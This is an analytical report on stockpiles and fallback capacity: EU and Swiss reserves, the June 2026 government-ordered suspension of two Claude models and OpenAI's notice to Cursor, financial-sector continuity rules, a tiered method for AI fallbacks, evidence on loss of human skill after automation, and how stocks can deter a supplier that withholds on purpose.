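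The biggest weakness of company stocks, as with oil under the IEA's 90-day rule, is that companies might have held part of the reserve anyway. If an importer normally keeps one month of sales in its warehouse and the law requires three, the law may add only two months. An inspector can compare the goods in the warehouse with the contract, but that doesn't show how much the company would have stored without it. To find out, officials would need records from before the duty began or from similar companies not subject to it.

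Loan guarantees can also expose the state to large losses. Switzerland backed loans for ocean-going ships to secure its transport, and in 2017 it lost CHF 355 million on them, more than its compulsory stocks cost in two and a half years. The loans for compulsory stocks caused no losses from 2023 to 2025.

### What the EU adopted in 2025

Finland wanted the EU to prepare for crises in a similar way, and in its 2024 decision the government supported a European strategy that would cover all policy areas and involve companies, voluntary organisations and citizens. The European Commission's stockpiling strategy of July 2025 took up much of this approach. It proposed lists of essential goods for different kinds of crisis, more cooperation with companies, and a network in which governments share experience and coordinate their stocks. It also proposed larger joint reserves, partly through rescEU,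 the EU's pool of emergency equipment and supplies, in which the Finnish agency already takes part.

The strategy didn't create compulsory company stocks or a European stockpile fee. Member states still mostly decide what to store, how much, and who pays. A government that wants to copy the Swiss contracts has to pass its own law and persuade its importers and consumers to pay.

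## When AI models were switched off: June 2026 and the rules on continuity

A company that rents an AI model over the internet cannot stockpile it the way a Swiss importer can keep four months of rice in a warehouse. The model runs on its developer's computers or a cloud provider's, and the customer loses it as soon as the developer stops processing requests. The customer's only buffer is the ability to do the work with a different model or with people.

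In June 2026, customers of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, suddenly lost access to its two newest models because of a US government order. No AI system refused to work or withheld anything.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) describes it as the first model of its class open to ordinary users. Anthropic offered the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

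At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

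The department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter from members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The act lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security reports that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so customers had no warning.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot check its account without the government's evidence.

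Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) describes them as cyber defenders. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days, but only on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers who rented it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still had no confirmed date, according to American Companies.

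In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to Fortune (2026). Another sudden withdrawal is less likely if officials raise their objections during these tests. The tests don't help when someone finds a way around the safeguards after release, as the government apparently believed had happened with Fable.

### What users fell back on

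Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout the outage (Fortune, 2026). Fable had been on sale for only three days, so most customers could easily return to the model they had used before. The outage would have been a much harder test if Fable had been on sale for a year and customers had built services that only it could run.

Users of Mythos 5 had no equal substitute. Losing it weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that businesses and governments in those countries had no contractual remedy. But they regard the danger to national security as prospective rather than immediate, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a government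 can update without Mythos.

Customers could fall back on older Claude models only because the order named two models and not the whole company. A customer can guard against a wider order by arranging access to a second developer, but a second American developer is subject to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same month Washington also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two American developers may therefore become unavailable at the same time, unlike the suppliers in Tucker and Daskin's drug model, which fail independently.

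A government can't remotely switch off an open-weight model, one whose parameters users have downloaded and run on their own computers. How well such a model can replace one that has been switched off depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. The gap might not matter for summarising letters.

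Providers also retire the models that customers rent as fallbacks. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 30 November 2026 as the tentative retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic could retire several other older Claude models by February 2027. A customer who relies on an older model has to find and test a new fallback every year or so, much as a hospital rotates its drug stock.

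### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. Its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes the 76 days' notice as the longest the contract allowed.

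OpenAI cited a lack of trust. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models until November but receive no new ones.

Cursor was less exposed than the announcement suggested. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of user traffic (International Business Times, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Users could also have opened their own accounts with OpenAI, or reached its models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. But several of Cursor's most convenient features worked only with models supplied through Cursor, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026). Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor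 (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*).

The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without naming a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the program, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds its advanced Astra model. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal also strengthens protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. OpenAI hasn't explained the reversal.

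### How much warning a buyer gets

OpenAI gives much longer notice when it retires a model for ordinary commercial reasons. It announced on 11 June 2026, the day before the government's order to Anthropic, that it would shut down GPT-5 in December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

| Case | Who decided | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | None | Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days |
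| OpenAI models in Cursor | OpenAI | 76 days | New agreement after 96 days, no cut-off |
| Retirement of GPT-5 | OpenAI | 183 days | Shutdown set for 11 December 2026 |

A company that needs 60 days to choose, test and integrate a new model could finish before the old one stopped working if it received the notice OpenAI gave Cursor, or OpenAI's usual retirement notice. After an order like the one in June, the company would need another way to work for up to 60 days. Fable returned sooner, but nobody could have known on 12 June that it would.

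Advance notice also gives the two sides time to settle. Cursor's users kept working while OpenAI and SpaceX negotiated, but Fable was off during the talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

If officials believe that attackers can misuse a model, they have a reason not to give notice, because a warning 76 days ahead would give the attackers 76 days to use it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. A law could meet much of that demand and still allow immediate orders, for instance by fixing in advance what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal. Buyers should still expect less warning of the most serious cut-offs than of others.

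### What EU and UK rules require of financial firms

The law already requires banks and insurers in the EU and the UK to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), by a computer scientist at Oxford, explains how these rules apply to AI and contrasts them with laws such as the EU's AI Act, which deal with whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. A bank could use a model that meets all those standards and still have no way to serve customers if the supplier withdrew it.

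The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other information technology. A financial firm must list the system in its inventory, test whether its services can withstand disruption, report incidents, plan for business continuity and manage the risk of depending on outside suppliers. The act also puts the most critical technology suppliers under direct oversight.

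In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority base their rules on services rather than technology. A firm must identify its important business services, such as payments, and list the people, systems and suppliers that each one depends on. For each service, it sets an impact tolerance, which is the longest or most extensive disruption that is tolerable. It must show that it can stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms had to meet these duties in full from 2025.

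An impact tolerance loosens the basic test for a buffer, because it allows the service to stop for a while. A firm stays within its tolerance if

**time to recover − time to survive ≤ impact tolerance**

Suppose a bank uses a rented model to check the documents of new customers, and its impact tolerance is five days without checks. If the model becomes unavailable, staff working overtime can check documents by hand for two days, but the bank needs 30 days to introduce a new model, so the service would be down for 28 days. To stay within its tolerance, the bank could train enough staff to keep up manual checks for 25 days, or test a second model in advance so that it can switch within seven days.

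Under a separate British law from 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators published the rules for these suppliers in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies but reported no designations so far.

These rules make a bank prepare for a cut-off, but they wouldn't have brought Fable back in June, because a British regulator can't overrule the US Commerce Department. The rules Shelby describes are for the financial sector, so a hospital that loses the same model may have no comparable plan.

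The duty to prepare matters because AI is already common in finance. Shelby cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which about three-quarters of firms said they used AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that few companies can build, accounted for about a sixth of uses. But Shelby finds that in many firms one department checks AI for fairness and accuracy while another plans for outages, and the two rarely share records, so a model can pass every review without appearing in any continuity plan.

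### Shelby's four tiers

To close that gap, Shelby proposes a method for deciding which AI systems need a fallback and how good that fallback has to be. He illustrates the method with invented examples and reports no trial in a real firm.

The firm begins by listing every AI component behind each important service, including those inside products it bought from others. It then rates how critical the component is to the service, and puts it into one of three classes according to what would happen without it:

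- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- **Degradable:** the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, for instance with manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** there is no workable fallback, so losing the component means losing the service.

Criticality and class together determine the tier.

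| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, seek assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and redesign the system so that a replacement becomes possible |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set an impact tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it and make sure that critical services don't come to depend on it |
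| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

The same kind of model can belong in different tiers. One of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model. The model is in Tier 1 if the bank has scrapped the old rules, and in Tier 2 if the bank keeps them up to date and ready to run. The old rules will probably miss some cases that the model would catch.

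Shelby recommends making a model substitutable by connecting it to a firm's software through an interface that works with several suppliers' models. This shortens the technical part of a switch, but firms still have to check the new model on their own work. Fable's users could quickly go back to an older Claude model because they had used it only days before.

### When a model gets worse instead of stopping

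Shelby would also extend impact tolerances to cover wrong answers. A model can keep replying on time while its answers get worse because the firm's customers have changed or the supplier has altered the model. A monitor that only checks whether the system responds will not detect this.

Google planned to retire two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and to send requests for them to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's list of retirements. A customer's software would keep running, but the answers, speed and cost would change. The new answers might well be better on average but worse for a particular customer's purpose.

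A lender could guard against this by testing the model on 500 old loan applications whose correct assessment it knows. If the model normally gets 480 right, the lender might decide in advance to switch to its fallback when the score drops below 465. Shelby doesn't propose these numbers, and a firm would have to find a threshold that catches real decline without triggering the fallback over chance variation. He concedes that monitoring is much harder when the model runs on the supplier's computers and may change without notice.

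### The contact centre that exists on paper

Shelby regards an untested fallback as the most neglected weakness. He gives the example of a firm that uses a language model as a customer-service assistant to answer customers' first questions. The assistant is highly critical, but the firm's contact centre still has enough staff to take over all the work, so the assistant is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. Managers then notice that the staff have little to do and cut their number. The continuity plan still names the contact centre as the fallback, but the assistant has moved toward Tier 1.

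Suppose a firm's customers send 10,000 queries a day, its AI assistant handles 8,000 of them, and one employee can answer 40. The firm needs 50 employees while the assistant works and 250 when it fails. If the firm keeps 100, they can answer 4,000 queries a day during an outage, and the backlog grows by 6,000 a day.

If the firm's impact tolerance is a two-day wait for an answer, it will breach the tolerance for customers who write more than 32 hours after the failure. By then the queue will hold 8,000 queries, which is two days' work for 100 people. To stay within the tolerance through a 19-day outage, the length of Fable's, the firm would need about 224 people to answer 17 days' worth of queries in that time.

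Cutting staff is tempting because the saving is large and immediate. At €40,000 a year each, the 150 people the firm let go would cost €6 million a year. In effect, the firm was spending that money on warm standby capacity.

A firm may not need to keep all 250 people. If only 4,000 of the daily queries are urgent, such as those about stolen bank cards, 100 people can answer them while the other queries wait. Rationing like this works as a fallback if the firm sets separate tolerances for urgent and ordinary queries and its staff practise sorting them. The firm could also give the spare staff other work and call them back when necessary, if that work can wait.

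People who no longer answer difficult queries may forget how, so Shelby wants firms to practise using their fallbacks regularly, as well as keeping enough staff. The contact centre could switch off the assistant for a day and measure how long customers wait. A one-day test would show whether the staff can do the work, but not whether they could keep it up for 19 days.

### Where the method is weakest

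Assigning components to tiers takes a lot of judgement. Shelby doesn't say how much effort or time is "acceptable" when a firm replaces a model, so one manager could label a model that takes 60 days to replace "substitutable" and another could label it "irreducible". A manager who wants to avoid the expense of Tier 1 has a reason to choose "substitutable". Shelby suggests that a numerical score for effort and time would help, but hasn't developed one. His table also leaves out components that are degradable but not critical, though these presumably need no more than Tier 4's light treatment.

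The method also assesses each firm separately. Shelby wants each firm to add up everything it gets from the same AI supplier, because several minor uses can together make that supplier critical. But no firm knows its competitors' plans. Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of the chips that run AI models. If 20 banks name the same second model as their fallback, each plan may be sound on its own, but the supplier might be unable to serve all 20 if they switch at once. The banks can't discover this by testing their fallbacks separately, so a regulator would have to compare their plans and ask the supplier how much spare capacity it has.

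## Keeping human skill in reserve

People who can do a job without its usual software are a form of standby capacity. Under Shelby's framework for AI outages, a firm should keep enough of these people, but they also have to be good enough at the work. Skill fades without use, and the best evidence on how quickly comes from medicine and aviation.

### Colonoscopies after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics were part of a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and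 without it on others.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in the profession.

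This was an observational study with no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

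The patients examined after the change were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower detection, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

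The examinations with AI add to the doubt. In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when using the software, also below the earlier rate of 28.4 per cent without it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A busier schedule or healthier patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. But doctors becoming less attentive might also lower both, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of AI.

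### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

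| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Detection did not differ significantly before and after AI in either group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor who expects the software back tomorrow may look less carefully than one who knows it has gone. If so, staff at a clinic that suddenly lost its software would perform like the Polish doctors at first and more like the Norwegian ones later.

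The Norwegian trial can't exclude a moderate loss of skill, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary progress may have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish the size or duration of any harm from relying on AI.

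In both countries the doctors still handled the camera and studied the screen themselves, so they kept practising most of their skills. These studies therefore provide little evidence about jobs in which software takes over the whole task.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Autopilots take over much of a pilot's work, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) brings together several studies of the effect on pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues also linked manual handling to recent flying.

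These studies are also observational, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. But the studies give employers a reason to ask when someone last did a job, not only how many years they have done it.

Some parts of a skill also last longer than others. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position. Research on other skills similarly suggests that people lose the ability to do mental and precision tasks faster than physical ones. A refresher course that only lets staff work the controls could therefore miss what they have forgotten.

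The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying and could not easily find out how often they flew by hand.

### Legal minimums for practice

Some American rules set a minimum amount of practice, as a minimum sustaining rate does for workers in an arms factory. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, which is 56 or 60 hours, or about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

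Such rules are easy to check, but they measure activity rather than ability. A quiet shift at a reactor gives an operator no practice in handling an accident, and a pilot can make three landings and still leave most of each flight to the autopilot. The reactor rules therefore also require an annual operating test and yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to test whether they could manage when the AI is unavailable.

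### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to look for errors, for instance in changes to important software. The organisation can pay to keep its people skilled, either by training them or by leaving them some routine work as practice. They use the model to study how much skill the organisation will choose to keep.

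In the model, each source of evidence adds to a total, E. People without special training contribute 0.25, skill contributes K, and a working checker contributes G. If staff wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound work, the chance of catching an error is

**Φ(√E − 1.645), where E = 0.25 + K + G**

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. When the checker fails, G drops to zero and the organisation can rely only on its people. Gan and Gan calculated how much skill the organisation would keep after a long time without an outage, for each of three checkers.

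| Checker (G) | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors caught with checker | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (2.25) | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium (6.25) | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong (16) | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, E is 16.73 while the checker works and 0.73 when it fails, so detection drops from 99.3 to 21.5 per cent when it fails. The organisation lets its skill decline because extra skill makes so little difference on an ordinary day. At a skill of 0.48, one more unit would raise detection by about 0.2 percentage points with the strong checker, but by about 10 points with the weak one.

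The organisation that buys the strong checker foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from every error it misses. Over a long run that includes outages, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weak checker. If all errors do similar harm whenever they occur, it is right to buy the strong checker and give up routine practice.

That choice is harder to defend when errors during an outage could be disastrous. The organisation could instead commit to catching at least half of all errors even during an outage. In the model, this raises its costs by about 15 per cent with the strong checker. Costs don't rise with the other two, because the organisation would already have kept enough skill. The incentive to keep skill is weaker still if others suffer most of the harm. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears only 30 per cent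 of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23 per cent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50 per cent.

All these figures come from a model, not from measurements. Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, including a skill loss of 15 per cent per period and a 3 per cent chance that a working checker fails in the next period. The main result also depends on people and software being substitutes. Some tools instead make experts more valuable, for instance because only an expert can interpret their output, and an organisation that buys such a tool may want to keep more skill. The model also leaves out people's tendency to trust a working tool too much.

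### How large the reserve has to be

Training that starts when the software fails can't help with work that must be done before the training is finished. Suppose a service needs a skill level of 1 throughout an outage, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The existing staff then have to cover the first four periods of the outage.

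If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they are below the required level from the second period on. To be at 1 in the fourth period, they need a starting level S such that S × 0.9³ = 1. That gives S = 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to count, the rule is

**starting skill ≥ required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)**

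The same arithmetic works for numbers of people. If a hospital always needs 100 nurses who can calculate drug doses without software, and a tenth of those who still can lose the ability each month, it has to start with 138 to have just over 100 after three months.

A stock of goods has to grow in proportion to the wait for new supplies, but a reserve of skill has to grow faster because some of the skill is lost during the wait. At the same rate of loss, the starting level has to be 2.09 if training takes eight periods and 3.19 if it takes twelve.

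Regular training can avoid the need for such a large reserve. If an existing programme trains ten new nurses every month, they replace the ten who lose the ability, and the hospital can start with 100. The reserve can also be smaller if staff regain their skill by doing the work during the outage, or if the outage is short. Buyers can't work out how long outages last from a supplier's average uptime, because a system that works 99 per cent of the time might be down for 14 minutes every day or for nearly four days in a row once a year.

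The hard part is measuring how fast skill declines. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that is otherwise sound, and testing staff with and without the checker. But in their example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items is too imprecise to detect the skill lost in one period. An employer would need larger tests, longer intervals between tests, or pooled results from many people. A single good score would be weak evidence that skills have not declined.

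### What it costs to keep people in practice

Unaided practice on real cases can harm the patients it is meant to protect. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic examined 100 of every 1,000 patients without AI to keep its doctors in practice, it would detect adenomas in about eight fewer patients.

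Having doctors practise without AI may disadvantage patients less than the trials suggest. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. The experienced doctors in Norway and those in a trial at Zhou's hospital found no more polyps with the software than without it. Clinics could also have doctors practise on simulators or recorded examinations, which put no patient at risk. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training, though a simulator may not reproduce the full range of cases that doctors meet in ordinary work.

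Keeping staff skilled is also not enough if there are too few of them, as in Shelby's example of the understaffed contact centre. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women, described by Sánchez, AI raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the image-reading workload by 44 per cent. If a hospital reduced its number of readers to match, each remaining reader would have to read almost 80 per cent more images during an AI outage, or women would have to wait longer for their results.

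Staff can also catch more errors in an outage if they reject more sound work. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent of sound items lets the organisation with the strong checker catch 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5. Someone then has to recheck or postpone four times as many sound items, so this works best where delay does little harm.

### Returning to manual work after a cyber-attack

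Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that old skills may not return by themselves when an organisation switches off a system, because skilled staff have left, nobody has written down what they knew, and those who remain have lost confidence in their own judgement. Organisations often assume that the skills will return. His argument is conceptual, and he acknowledges that no independent account shows how one of his examples, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, affected its recruiters' judgement. Two cyber-attacks provide better evidence of how people cope without their usual systems, although neither involved the loss of an AI system.

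On 23 December 2015, hackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had also damaged the control systems, so workers were still operating breakers by hand more than two months later. Customers had their normal supply, but the companies needed people on site to do what an operator had previously done from a control room.

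Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network to ransomware on 19 March 2019. Its smelters kept production normal by doing more work manually. The division that turns aluminium into profiles and other parts was running at about half its normal output two days later and at 70 to 80 per cent after a week, except for its building-systems unit, which was almost at a standstill. Some retired employees came back to help their former colleagues work without computers.

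Like the retired workers who had once assembled Stinger missiles, those employees were an unplanned reserve, and such a reserve shrinks every year. A company that wants to rely on former staff could keep a list of them, pay them to attend an annual exercise and have them train younger colleagues.

Workers in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro could take over only because they could still operate the equipment by hand. A company that automates a plant therefore has to keep the manual controls, paper copies of essential instructions, and the people who know how to use them.

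## What the cases share, and what changes when a supplier withholds on purpose

Oil stored in a salt cavern and smelter workers who can run a plant by hand are both buffers. The table compares them with the other main cases.

| What is kept | Who holds it; who pays | What triggers its use | How long it lasts | How long replacement takes | Use and main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German lignite plants | Power companies; a €1.6 billion state-aid scheme | Grid operator's warning; in 2022, a risk to gas or power supply | As long as fuel and staff do | Up to 11 days to full output | Ran in two winters from 2022, after parliament changed the rules |
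| IEA oil stocks | Governments, agencies, companies; taxpayers and fuel buyers | Unanimous agreement | 40 days for 400 million barrels at a loss of 10 million a day | Gulf crude exports still 18% down after seven months | Released in 2026; slow delivery, too little diesel |
| US stockpile of N95 masks | Federal government; taxpayers | State request, federal decision | 4 days in December 2019 | 10 months to reach a third of the goal | Used in the pandemic; too few replaced after 2009 |
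| Baltimore vaccine plant | Emergent BioSolutions; US government | Government order | As long as it can produce | Started within months | Used in 2020–21; contaminated batches |
| US Tomahawk missiles | US military; taxpayers | War | About a third fired in 39 days | Until late 2030 | Used in 2026; years of small orders |
| American chip plants | Companies; taxpayers and customers | None, they run all the time | As long as foreign inputs arrive | Two to five years for a new plant | No cut-off yet; packaging still in Taiwan |
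| EU minerals pilot | Partners at two ports; €14 million from the EU | No published rule | About 9 days of two rare earths | 10 to 15 years for a mine | Unused; too late for China's 2025 controls |
| Finnish reserves | State and importers; energy users | For oil, a joint IEA release | Targets of 5 months for fuel, 6 for grain | Varies by good | Oil pledged in 2026; fee revenue had almost halved |
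| Swiss company stocks | Companies; their customers | Government order in a severe shortage | Targets of 3 to 4.5 months for most goods | Varies by good | Frequent use of medicines; one fell to nine days' cover |
| Fallbacks for rented AI models | Customers | Loss of the usual model | Until the developer retires the fallback | 19 days until Fable 5 returned | Used in June 2026; no equal to Mythos 5 |
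| Manual skill at Norsk Hydro | The company | Cyber-attack | Fades without practice | One division at 70–80% of output after a week | Used in 2019; one unit almost stopped |

The rate of release matters as much as the volume. In 2026 the US oil reserve held more than twice what the government had promised to release, but deliveries still fell months behind schedule. Slow decisions delay supplies just as slow pumps do, and many state health departments lost time because they didn't know how to request medical supplies.

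Untested buffers tend to perform worse than expected. The vaccine plant in Baltimore and the shell plant in Mesquite both relied on processes unproven at full scale, whereas Germany's lignite plants had to demonstrate their start-up times in advance.

Reserve budgets shrink in quiet years, when full warehouses look wasteful. The United States bought no Stinger missiles for 18 years and hardly any masks in the decade before the pandemic. During the Cold War, Sweden kept 330 tonnes of coffee at a single site and replaced it every six months, selling the old coffee to cafés and supermarkets. Engelsberg Ideas' *Securing Scandinavia* reports that most Western countries later gave up the vast majority of their reserves, though they usually kept the petrol, while Finland kept its reserves throughout.

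A stock works best when it lasts until new production arrives. Most European carmakers got through the Nexperia export ban with a few weeks' supply of chips because exports resumed before the chips ran out. Four days' worth of masks was not enough because factories needed months to supply more.

These cases probably make buffers look worse than they are, because auditors and reporters rarely examine a stock that ends a shortage before anyone notices it. But several of the buffers in the table have never faced the emergency they were built for, so their weaknesses may not have shown yet.

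### How a stock can deter a supplier

A buyer's stockpile doesn't make an earthquake less likely. But a supplier thinking of stopping deliveries to win a concession will consider how long the buyer can hold out, so a large enough stock may prevent the cut-off altogether. Deliberate cut-offs have become a more pressing concern. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in a paper for the 2025 *NBER Macro Annual*, describe a recent resurgence of economic threats as a form of coercion.

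Take a supplier that loses €2 million for every day it withholds a good. If the buyer gives in, the supplier gains a concession worth €100 million, and both sides know that the buyer will give in when its stock runs out. With a 30-day stock, the supplier loses €60 million while it waits and comes out €40 million ahead, so it withholds. With a 60-day stock, waiting would cost it €120 million, €20 million more than the concession is worth, so it keeps delivering. The break-even point is 50 days, and in general a stock deters if

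**days of cover > value of the concession ÷ supplier's daily loss**

If a supplier thinks the buyer has only a 50% chance of giving in, its expected gain would be €50 million, and a stock lasting just over 25 days would deter it.

Using the stock for an accident weakens this protection. If a storm uses up 15 days of the 60-day stock, withholding through the remaining 45 days would cost the supplier only €90 million, so withholding is profitable until the buyer has refilled the stock. A buyer that wants protection against both accidents and deliberate withholding needs a larger stock than either requires alone.

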